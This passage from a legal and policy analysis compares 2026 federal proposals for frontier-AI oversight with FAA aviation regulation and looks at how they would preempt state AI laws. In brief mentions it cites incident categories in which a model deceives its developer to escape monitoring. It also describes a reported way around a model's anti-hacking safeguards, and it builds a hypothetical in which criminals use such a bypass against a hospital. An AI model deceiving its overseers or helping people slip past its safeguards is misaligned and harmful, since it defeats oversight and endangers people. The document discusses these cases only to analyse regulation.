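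Congress could also limit the agency's discretion by making it sue for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. Anthropic also suggests holding equally capable models to the same standards and giving developers a fast route to judicial review.

Anthropic's framework is less like the FAA than Amodei's essay implies. A new airliner cannot enter service until the FAA has approved its design, whereas a developer could generally release a model unless the agency had already found a violation. If Congress adopted the tightest limits on the agency's power, the agency could not block a model that its own experts thought dangerous unless the developer or the evaluator agreed. Those limits would protect companies from political favoritism, which was one of Amodei's concerns, but they would make oversight depend heavily on the evaluators. Anthropic concedes that a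 mature evaluation industry does not yet exist.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the bills in Congress

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed a weaker federal role. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would assign evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests models in partnership with developers. Once it had enough staff and expertise, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

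OpenAI writes that democratic governments must determine the rules for AI, yet its plan leaves every release decision to a company. The best argument for the plan is that a new institution should take on powers only as it develops the expertise to use them. Developers would also find it awkward to ignore a published federal warning. But the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organization, points out that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. No agreed methods exist for measuring some of the risks CAISI would have to evaluate, such as loss of control.

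Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would require large developers to hire private auditors, licensed by CAISI, twice a year. The auditors would check whether developers were complying with the law and whether their precautions against catastrophe were adequate. These rules would expire after three years, as would a clause preempting state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

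Each violation could cost up to $1 million, with every day counting separately, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court for an injunction. But it was unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that a developer could hire an auditor, open its records and then perhaps do nothing about the results. Bullock still considered the draft the best federal attempt so far, mainly because it would build expertise inside the government before a crisis. However, Bullock opposed passing it with such broad preemption.

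In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft. The act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license the private reviewers. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would publish safety frameworks and pay for annual audits. The licensed reviewers would assess only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

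The reviewers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test is much looser than the technical specifications in many FAA design rules. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the benefits of a model that might speed up drug research and also help someone make a pathogen. However, a reviewer would have a reason to be careful, because it could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the license by showing that it had identified the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice.

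Two other bills would give the government more direct power. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, with steep daily fines for violations (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a model that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

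The White House opposed a new AI agency in its March 2026 policy framework. None of the bills appears to have become law, and any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A selective tracker of AI bills kept by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one as enacted by August, the 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

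### The June order and the export controls

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models to designate as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars reading these provisions as authorizing any mandatory license or permit to release a model.

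*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that this clause rejected mandatory approval while the order created the kind of test that such approval would need. But the test covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering Claude Fable 5, which the company had released three days earlier, and the more restricted Mythos 5. The directive barred access by any foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the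 first known use of export controls of its kind.

The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company said it supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear and fair rules. Users got the models back on July 1.

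OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On June 26 it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Twelve days later the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that complying with such a request is hardly voluntary when the company has just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a persistent critic of President Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. ChinaTechNews's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that officials had begun deciding which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

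The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

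### Why executive action alone displaces little state law

Field preemption depends on what Congress intended, and a voluntary presidential program is almost no evidence of that. According to Just Security, the June order cites no existing statute that could support a permit system, and creating one without such authority would require a new law. An unpublished framework that developers may decline to follow also lacks the force of law. A company that claimed exemption from a state AI law because it had cooperated with the NSA's review would have no federal duty to cite. The Supreme Court's recent decision in *Hencely* would make its argument even harder, because the company could cite only a general federal interest.

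Export controls rest on a statute, so the June directive probably could have overridden a conflicting state law. Suppose a state had ordered Anthropic to give its auditors access to Fable 5, and some of those auditors were foreign nationals. Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments, and the directive would have prevailed under conflict preemption. It would be much harder to infer that Congress had reserved AI safety for federal law, because export-control law governs the transfer of many kinds of technology and has no special scheme for testing AI models.

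In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That vote alone would not rule out preemption, since the *Burbank* majority found it despite a dropped preemption clause. But the majority could cite three statutes that gave federal agencies authority over aircraft or their noise, and no similar statute exists for frontier models.

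### The state laws at stake

California, New York and Illinois have enacted the state laws closest to what a federal agency would do. All three require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and require safety reports on new frontier models, generally those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must also report serious safety incidents. The laws differ mostly in how quickly developers must report, the penalties for violations and who checks compliance.

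| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |
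| Ownership and business filings with the state | Not required | Required for large developers | Required for large developers |

These state laws mostly require disclosure, and none requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model, so a developer can comply without doing much. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which met California's requirements with a framework that described its precautions only briefly and generally. New York's financial regulator has some power to write more detailed rules, but the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to do so. Auditors under the Illinois law will work for the companies they audit, and Bullock expects them to compete by being undemanding.

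OpenAI sees the similarity between the three laws as an advantage. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states can create a national standard by copying one another until Congress acts. He also wants states to stay out of highly technical reviews and national security decisions. A developer that complied with the strictest of the three laws would satisfy much of the others, so the burden of a patchwork is still modest. It would grow if a fourth state began testing models itself.

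### How the proposals compare with the FAA

None of the main 2026 proposals includes an equivalent of the FAA's type certificate. The closest thing to a mandatory test before release is OpenAI's proposed CAISI evaluation, which the developer could disregard. Reviews under the FRONTIER Act would focus on how a developer manages risk, so they are more like the FAA's production certificate, which covers a manufacturer's quality system. But the manufacturer already has an approved design to match, while an AI developer would mostly be following a plan it wrote itself.

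The FAA also regulates how airlines and pilots use aircraft. The duties Anthropic proposes would apply to developers, but not to a hospital or bank that used someone else's model carelessly. An agency built on this plan would therefore resemble the part of the FAA that regulates manufacturers, where courts have been least willing to find that federal regulation displaces state standards of care.

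Pilots and mechanics need federal certificates, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposes licensing the engineers who train models or the people who use them. Anthropic would instead have each developer name a corporate officer responsible for its safety framework. Outside reviewers are the people most likely to need a license.

A federal AI office would also start out much smaller than the FAA. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, while the FAA's budget is roughly $24 billion. Much of the FAA's money pays for air traffic control, so the gap in funding for safety oversight is smaller. Still, FAA field offices regularly inspect airlines and repair shops, while most of the AI proposals rely on private reviewers and on documents that developers write.

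The proposed reporting rules are closer to aviation practice. Anthropic's proposal would give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, including the theft of a model or a case in which a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring. Reports of events that hurt no one can reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster. But the proposal would send incident reports to the same agency that enforces the rules, whereas in aviation the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the FAA, so the agency that approved a plane is not the only one to judge whether the approval was a mistake.

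The agency Anthropic proposes could restrict a released model in an emergency, much as the FAA can order urgent repairs or ground an entire type of aircraft. Grounding aircraft is easier, though, because the FAA knows where the planes are. An order to stop offering a model works only while the developer runs it on its own computers, because the developer cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

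### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Under a program the FAA created in 2005, an approved manufacturer can choose employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. This gives the FAA access to engineers it could not easily hire, but those engineers work for the company whose designs they approve.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how FAA oversight can fail. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat farther forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and during development made it more powerful and let it operate at lower speeds. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had misled FAA officials about that change. Those officials set training requirements, and as a result the plane's pilot manuals did not mention the software.

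The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered the plane's flight-control software on a Lion Air flight and then an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash, after regulators in China and Europe had. A House committee investigation concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing's employees had conflicts of interest. Congress then required the FAA to approve the individual employees who review airliners on its behalf, and made it an offense for their managers to interfere with that work.

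The AI proposals would avoid part of this problem by using outside organizations instead of the developer's own staff. The FRONTIER Act would require reviewers to show their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. But an outside reviewer that depends on a few large clients can also come under pressure, so Anthropic suggests assigning reviewers randomly or paying them from a common fund.

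Boeing also changed the MAX's software and then concealed the change, a problem that independent reviewers would not have solved. A reviewer of an AI model would likewise depend on what the developer chose to reveal. Anthropic's proposal would help by letting evaluators question the developer, see unredacted reports and publish complaints about the developer's treatment of them. Rules on updates would matter too, because a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools soon after a review. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to define which changes are substantial enough to need a new risk assessment.

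A government that tested frontier models itself would avoid the conflict of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. The FAA delegates partly because it has so many designs and modifications to approve, a problem an AI agency would not have at first. The agency would have more trouble hiring people who understand the models, since the developers can pay them far more.

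## What each view predicts for state AI laws and lawsuits

None of the 2026 proposals copies the FAA closely, so the three views are easiest to compare on an imaginary statute that closely adapts the Aviation Act to frontier models. A developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would need a federal agency's approval before releasing it. The agency would write "minimum standards" of safety and could block or reverse a release. Its general rule, modeled on the careless-or-reckless rule, would forbid anyone to deploy a model so carelessly or recklessly as to endanger another person's life or property. A savings clause would add the statute's remedies to "any other remedies provided by law". The statute would not mention state safety law or let injured people sue for damages under federal law.

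Congress has the power to displace state law with a statute like this. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating on a subject unless it also regulates private parties there. This statute would meet that condition by imposing duties on developers. It is less clear what Congress would have intended. When Congress reuses words whose meaning courts have settled, judges usually assume it intended that meaning. But courts have not settled how the Aviation Act's words affect state law, so copying them would bring the same disagreement into AI law.

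The table applies the three views to four state measures. "Falls" means that federal law would preempt the measure.

| State measure | Broad-field view | Savings-clause view | Limited-field view | Nearest aviation case | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Falls | Falls | Falls, at least for models the agency reviews | *Burbank*; *Tweed* | High |
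| Conditions on the state's own AI purchases | Survives | Survives | Survives | The Concorde cases | High |
| Duty to publish a safety framework and report incidents, before the agency has reporting rules | Probably falls | Could go either way | Probably survives | *Goodspeed* | Low |
| The same duty, after the agency writes detailed incident-reporting rules | Falls | Probably falls | Incident reports fall; the framework duty probably survives | The kiosk case | Medium |
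| Negligence suit after a cyberattack | Proceeds under the federal standard | Proceeds under the state standard | State standard for the model's design, federal standard for how the developer ran it | *Bradshaw*; *Cleveland*; *Sikkelee* | High that some claim survives; medium on the standard |

### A release ban and a purchasing rule

New York's RAISE Act originally forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to the National Law Review, the act defined this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human involvement and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The amended law removed the ban, according to Cooley's *New York's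 Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

If a state reenacted the ban with the hypothetical statute in force, the ban would be preempted under all three views. On the broad-field view, the state would be deciding a question Congress had given to the agency. The closest aviation case is *Tweed*, where Connecticut tried to stop a runway extension that the FAA had reviewed and accepted. The savings clause would not protect the ban, because the clause preserves remedies and a ban is direct regulation.

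The limited-field view probably gives the state little more protection for a release ban. It left engine design to state law in damages suits, which the Third Circuit distinguished in *Sikkelee* from the state regulations preempted in the oil-tanker cases. A release ban is the same kind of regulation. Releases would also be the activity the agency regulated most closely.

A state could argue that there is no conflict, because approval permits a release without requiring one, and a developer could obey both governments by keeping its model off the market. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Bartlett*, one of the generic-drug cases, holding that a company does not have to stop selling its product to escape a conflict between federal and state duties.

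States would have more room to regulate models below the federal threshold, where the agency would have no authority over releases. A developer could reply that Congress had deliberately left those models unregulated, but under the propeller-guard case it would need evidence of such a policy.

A state might also ask a judge to forbid a release as a public nuisance. An injunction is a common-law remedy, so the savings clause appears to cover it. But the order would have the same effect as a state ban, so a judge would probably treat it the same way.

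Purchasing rules are different because the state is acting as a customer. A state might buy a chatbot for its benefits offices only if the developer supplies its test results and accepts an annual audit, but the developer could still sell the same model to everyone else. The Port Authority could set noise limits at Kennedy airport because it owned the airport, while Burbank could not impose a curfew on an airport owned by Lockheed. The comparison is imperfect, since courts gave airport owners this power partly because they must compensate neighbors for noise.

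Two Supreme Court labor cases are a better guide to what states can require when they buy AI. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labor agreement from the contractors on a cleanup project it was paying for. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), it struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct unrelated to them. A state could therefore insist on tests of a chatbot it was buying, but it would risk preemption if it refused to deal with any developer that had ever released a model anywhere that the state considered too risky.

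The Trump administration wants broad preemption but has not asked for power over state purchasing. *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be*, from the legal newsletter lawsnap, lists state procurement among the matters that the White House framework of March 2026 would leave to the states. Congress can restrict what a government does as an owner, as it did with East Hampton's airport, but the imaginary statute contains no such restriction.

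### A disclosure law before the agency has written rules

It is harder to say whether California's SB 53 regulates safety at all, because developers write their own safety frameworks and the state does not decide how much risk is acceptable.

The state's best answer is that it regulates information. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) distinguish transparency from safety, describing the law's aim as "more transparency" and adding that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. A developer can comply without changing its model. Connecticut's wetlands permit requirement affected the airport in *Goodspeed* more directly, because the owner could not cut its trees without a permit, and the Second Circuit still upheld the requirement.

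However, Connecticut's law did not mention airports, whereas SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, and the legislature passed it out of concern about catastrophes. Courts that look at a law's purpose would probably place SB 53 in a field called "frontier AI safety". Publication can also change what companies do, since a developer may not want to admit that it has no plan for protecting its model from theft.

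A state also cannot assume that duties to provide information fall outside a preempted safety field. In the blood-clot cases, airlines defeated claims based on a duty to warn passengers. But the Fifth Circuit was partly worried that such warnings would distract passengers from federal messages, which a document on a developer's website would not do.

On the broad-field view, SB 53 would probably be preempted on the day the federal statute took effect, just as the curfew in *Burbank* was preempted before federal agencies had finished their noise rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, goes much further. It argues that a Senate bill directing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help write voluntary best practices would enable federal agencies to occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so displace state law. That argument is weak because voluntary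 guidance binds no one. It would be much stronger if a federal agency could block releases.

The savings clause gives California limited help because SB 53 provides no remedy for an injured person. But the state could cite *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), where, as the Third Circuit recounts, the Supreme Court observed that before 1978 the Aviation Act's clause had let states regulate fares within their borders and enforce their own laws against deceptive trade practices. On that reading, the clause preserved more than claims for damages. However, the Court's remark concerned the economics of air travel, and California would be using it to defend a safety law. A judge who took the savings-clause view could decide either way.

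The limited-field view favors the state at this stage, because an agency that had written no rules on frameworks or incident reports would have left those subjects to the states. A developer's best reply is that the general duty not to deploy models carelessly already covers safety management. The developer would have to explain why that duty, which concerns endangering people, also governs what a company publishes.

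### After the agency writes reporting rules

Suppose the agency adopts detailed rules on incidents, like those in the Great American AI Act discussion draft. The draft's deadlines match California's but not those of New York and Illinois, and it defines an incident differently from all three states. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws require actual harm while the draft does not, and that the draft leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring.

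A developer could comply with all of these laws by reporting more events, sooner, to more offices, which is a nuisance but not a conflict. California has also reduced the duplication. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state's emergency services office may designate a federal standard that is similar to SB 53 or stricter, and developers that meet it get a safe harbor. The California Legislature also lets officials share reports with the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. A developer would struggle to show that reporting on these terms obstructed the federal agency's work.

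None of this matters if federal law occupies the field, because then even an identical state rule is preempted. The new rules would therefore weaken the state's position most in courts that take the limited-field view. The agency could displace the state's law one subject at a time. Under the reasoning of the kiosk case, SB 53 would lose its incident-reporting requirement but would probably keep its framework requirement until the agency wrote a rule on frameworks too.

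Courts would then have to decide how broadly to define each subject. If a model deceived its developer and hurt someone, California would require a report even though the federal list did not include deception. A court would reject that requirement if it defined the field as all AI incident reporting, but uphold it if it defined the field as only the incidents on the federal list. The handrail and wheelchair cases give no firm guidance on which definition is right, so predictions deserve only moderate confidence, even with a detailed federal rule to compare.

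A state would have a stronger case under its general consumer law. An attorney general could sue a developer that lied to customers about its safety tests, because the same law applies to companies that lie about any other product. Suing over a lie to the federal agency would be much riskier. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted state claims that a company had defrauded the Food and Drug Administration.

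### Whose standard of care applies after a cyberattack

For the negligence suit, suppose the agency has approved a model, and the developer runs it on its own computers and sells access. Security researchers tell the developer that phrasing requests a certain way gets around the model's safeguards against helping hackers. The developer does nothing for two months. Criminals then use the method to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is badly injured because her surgeons cannot open her scans. She sues the developer for negligence and for selling a defective product.

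On the broad-field view, the jury would ask whether the developer had deployed the model carelessly or recklessly. The Tenth Circuit, quoting the Ninth, says local law still governs the other parts of a negligence claim, including causation, damages and the choice of remedies. Ignoring a reported weakness for two months could well be careless, so this patient might do about as well as under ordinary negligence law. She would probably lose her product claim if it depended on liability without fault, as the co-pilot in *Fabia* lost his no-fault claims.

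Even among courts that take this view, the plaintiff's choice of court would matter. Under *Abdullah*, she could rely on the general federal rule. In cases about warnings, the Fifth Circuit requires a violation of a specific federal rule. If a judge extended that requirement to software fixes, and the agency had set no deadline for closing a known bypass, she would have no violation to prove.

On the savings-clause view, the patient could bring her entire state-law claim. If her state imposed a stricter duty than ordinary care, the jury would apply it. Where state law allowed, she could also sue over a defective product without proving fault, unless a particular federal rule preempted that claim.

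Under the limited-field view, the outcome would depend on what the plaintiff blamed. A complaint about how the developer trained the model resembles an aircraft design claim, so it would proceed under state standards. A complaint about how the developer ran its service is closer to a claim about a flight crew's conduct, so the federal rule would apply. In aviation these claims usually have different targets, since Lycoming built an engine and Mesa flew a plane, but here one company trained the model and ran the service.

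The definition of "deploy" could settle the matter. FAA rules define operating an aircraft to include authorizing someone else to use it, as the Third Circuit notes. If the AI agency borrowed that definition, a developer selling access to its model would be deploying it every day, and the federal rule would cover most of what happened after launch. A developer that published its model for download could argue that its deployment ended at publication. The ruling in the JetBlue deplaning suit supports such a cutoff. The magistrate judge reasoned that the federal standard stops applying after the plane lands (Curley 2026, *FAA Doesn't Preempt Duty In JetBlue Deplaning Injury Suit*).

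### What the patient must prove

Whichever standard applied, breach might be the easiest part of her negligence claim to prove, because the researchers' warning is a dated document she could use as evidence. She would still need an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done in those two months. The passengers in *Bradshaw* had no expert, and the airlines won without a trial.

Causation would be harder to prove. The developer would argue that the criminals injured her and could have done it with another company's model. State courts often hold a defendant responsible for a crime it should have foreseen, and someone had told this developer exactly how the misuse would work. Whether the attack would have succeeded anyway is a question of fact, and she would need records from both the developer and the hospital to answer it.

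For the product claim, Pennsylvania law, as the Third Circuit set it out in *Sikkelee*, requires a claimant to prove that the product was defective, that the defect caused the injury, and that the defect existed when the product left the seller's hands. She could prove a defect by showing either that ordinary consumers could not have known of the danger and would not accept it, or that the likelihood and seriousness of the harm outweighed the cost of preventing it. The second test suits her case, because adding a filter for a known trick costs little compared with the harm of disabling a hospital.

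The plaintiff would first have to persuade the court that access to an online model is a product. A model that stays on the developer's computers also never leaves the seller's hands in the ordinary sense, and the developer may have altered it many times since approval. In *Sikkelee*, another company had rebuilt the carburetor, but the court still let the jury decide whether the later changes were substantial.

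### Whether approval is a defense

Approval would not automatically defeat the suit under any of the three views. In *Sikkelee*, the Third Circuit refused to treat a type certificate as proof of due care, citing its own 1964 decision that federal approval of a propeller system was not conclusive. A jury could treat the agency's approval as evidence that the developer had been careful up to that point, and might give it considerable weight.

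The defense would be stronger if the patient challenged something the agency had specifically decided. For example, the agency might have approved letting verified security professionals use the model to look for software flaws, because defenders needed the help. A verdict that the developer was negligent to allow this would contradict that approval, and federal law would probably prevail, even on the savings-clause view. The bypass is different because the agency never decided that it was acceptable.

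The federal government might ask for more protection for developers than this. If a court adopted the position in the government's 2019 *Sikkelee* brief, the patient could not sue over an agency-approved safeguard, no matter how weak it proved, unless the developer had broken a federal obligation.

### Whether the developer could have fixed the model on its own

The developer's other defense is that federal law prevented it from changing an approved model. Preemption is a defense, so the developer would have to prove this. Three possible rules on updates would lead to different results:

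- **Fix first, notify later.** As in *Wyeth*, the claim would survive unless the developer had clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the fix.
- **Self-approval of small changes.** The FAA allows something like this. The Third Circuit notes that holders of one kind of FAA authorization may make minor design changes with no further approval. The parties would then argue about whether closing the bypass was minor.
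- **Advance approval of every change.** Courts could divide here as the judges did in *Sikkelee*. On the majority's test the patient should win, since it is hard to imagine an agency refusing to close a known hole. On Judge Roth's test the claim about the model itself would fail, because the developer could not have acted alone.

The patient can get around Roth's rule by suing over failures that the developer could have fixed without changing the model, such as not watching for suspicious accounts, not suspending the attackers or not warning customers. The FAA took a similar position in *Sikkelee*. It thought a certificate would not conflict with claims about a manufacturer's negligence after the certificate was issued, such as its handling of a problem it had learned about. A sensible lawyer would focus on the two months of inaction rather than on how the developer trained the model.

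The plaintiff should be more careful about arguing that the developer ought to have switched the model off. The developer could cite *Bartlett*, under which a company need not leave the market to satisfy state law. That defense is stronger if she argues for permanent withdrawal than if she argues for a pause of a few days, and the Court has not had to distinguish the two.

A claim that the developer hid the bypass from the agency would probably fail, as the reporting claim did in *Sikkelee*, where the Third Circuit cited *Buckman* by way of comparison. This could make it hard for claimants to win on the broad-field view, because they would need a federal violation, and the clearest one might be a breach of a duty owed only to the agency. The government's 2019 brief accepted such suits, so its position is more favorable to victims on this point than the court's.

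### Which court hears the case

The predictions on release bans and purchasing should hold in most courts. The others could vary by circuit, so the nearly identical disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois could fare differently. A developer challenging SB 53 in federal court would normally sue in California, where the Ninth Circuit's test favors the state until the agency writes detailed rules. A challenge to New York's law would go to the Second Circuit, which asks how far a state law intrudes on a safety field and has ruled both for and against states. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, which has said little on the subject. In a 2007 aviation case it remarked that Illinois tort law supplied the claim for relief, but only after the defendants had abandoned their argument that federal law displaced it.

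The injured patient's position would also vary by court. A federal judge in Tulsa, with *Bradshaw* as the closest guide, would probably apply the federal standard to how the developer ran its service. A judge in Philadelphia would start from *Sikkelee* if the patient blamed the model's design. The Third Circuit observed in 2016 that trial judges in Georgia and Florida were still applying the savings-clause cases, which broadly protect state claims, years after the Supreme Court had undercut part of those cases' reasoning.

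None of these aviation decisions would bind a judge interpreting a new AI statute, though lawyers would cite them. Federal appeals courts' readings of federal law don't bind state courts either, and the Washington Supreme Court and New York's appellate judges have already reached different conclusions about aircraft design. The developer could try to move a patient's case from state to federal court if the two were citizens of different states. A suit filed in Tulsa's county court reached federal judges this way in *Bradshaw*.

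## Differences between aviation and AI, and the effect of explicit wording

How much weight a judge gave the aviation cases would depend partly on whether the facts that led courts to find that federal law occupied the field of aviation are also true of frontier AI, and partly on whether Congress had explicitly addressed preemption in the statute.

### Airspace and the market for AI models

The best argument for a single aviation regulator is that aircraft from every state use the same sky and could collide if they followed different rules. FAA controllers therefore clear each airline flight to taxi, take off and land. Frontier models do not share a space in this way, so if New York restricts a model, it does not become more dangerous in Ohio. An AI agency would also review a model once, or once for each major update, and would not supervise the conversations that followed. It would have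 nothing like the minute-by-minute control of flights that impressed the Supreme Court in *Burbank*.

The *Burbank* majority also relied on Congress's declaration of national sovereignty over the airspace. Congress has made no such declaration about AI models, which run in data centers on land that state and local governments regulate. A declaration would add little, because Congress can already regulate the models under its power over interstate commerce.

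The new agency would also start with few rules and might take years to write the rest. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, no one had settled which incidents operators must report. AI incidents may be harder to define. Until the rules existed, only a court that followed *Burbank* would be likely to find that federal law occupied the field.

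Other facts favor federal control. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe model development as a national market, with similar products, very high upfront costs and low costs for each additional customer. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a state that forced it to change its training would in effect decide for every other state. Judge Bea made much the same point about aircraft manufacturers. The federal government also has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers for testing models, as OpenAI notes, and no state can match them.

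The most serious AI risks cross state lines, but that supports a federal minimum more clearly than it supports displacing stricter state laws. A virus engineered with a poorly protected model could kill people everywhere, and a strict California rule would make that less likely. The reason to preempt such a rule is the cost it would impose on developers and customers elsewhere.

The largest difference is in how people use the technology. Planes are used almost entirely for flying, whereas one AI model can help a doctor read a scan, a bank assess a mortgage and a teacher mark essays. States have long regulated medicine, insurance and schools. If a court defined the preempted field as "AI safety", federal law could displace a state's rules on medical care because a doctor had consulted a chatbot. New Mexico's dispute over alcohol on planes raised a similar problem on a much smaller scale.

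Downloadable models are another reason to leave the states some power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House text extends the order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. It apparently would not cover a stranger who had already downloaded the model and was working alone. A state could still use its own criminal or negligence law against that person, unless federal law had displaced all state law on the subject.

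These differences support a smaller preempted field than the one some courts have found in aviation. It would cover the testing and release of the most capable models and leave the regulation of most uses to the states.

### What nuclear power adds

Nuclear power is a firmer precedent than aviation for federal preemption of an entire field. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, and that ruling binds lower courts. The Court has never held the same for air safety as a whole. The nuclear statute also gives judges clearer guidance, because Congress added a provision in 1959 that preserves state regulation for purposes other than protection against radiation, while the Aviation Act does not divide state and federal authority in this way.

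The federal government also supervises reactors much more closely than any of the AI proposals would have it supervise AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plants and, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins, keeps two inspectors at every commercial site.

Even so, *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) explains that the nuclear field covers the construction and operation of plants and state laws "motivated by radiological concerns", but that many other state laws on nuclear plants survive. The 1983 decision upheld a California law that blocked new reactors until the federal government found a way to dispose of their waste, because the Court accepted that the state was worried about cost.

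A test based on a state's purpose would produce odd results for AI. SB 53 would probably be preempted because it was passed to address catastrophic risks. A state that blocked a developer's data center because of the strain on the state's power grid would probably win, even if that delayed a new model by a year. Legislators could also tailor their stated reasons to the test.

Nuclear law is less helpful to a developer facing a lawsuit. The developer could cite the Supreme Court's holding that federal law occupies the field, but it would also have to address *Silkwood*, in which the jury applied Oklahoma's standards and awarded punitive damages. *Abdullah* and *Bradshaw* better support a federal standard of care, though other judges dispute them. The developer could also cite the Third Circuit's Three Mile Island decisions, which used a federal standard in nuclear injury suits, but those come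 from a lower court.

If a state's lawyers cite nuclear power, they gain a strong argument that damages suits survive preemption, but they concede that federal law can occupy the whole field of safety regulation. If they cite aviation, they can argue that federal law occupies only closely regulated activities, but a judge may prefer the view that it occupies the whole field.

### Naming what states may not do

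Congress could avoid most of this argument by listing the state measures it wants to displace. The 2025 and 2026 proposals do this with varying precision.

| Proposal | State measures it would displace | Effect on damages suits |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | Disputed |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Many laws that put "undue burdens" on developers | Would limit developers' liability for other people's misuse |
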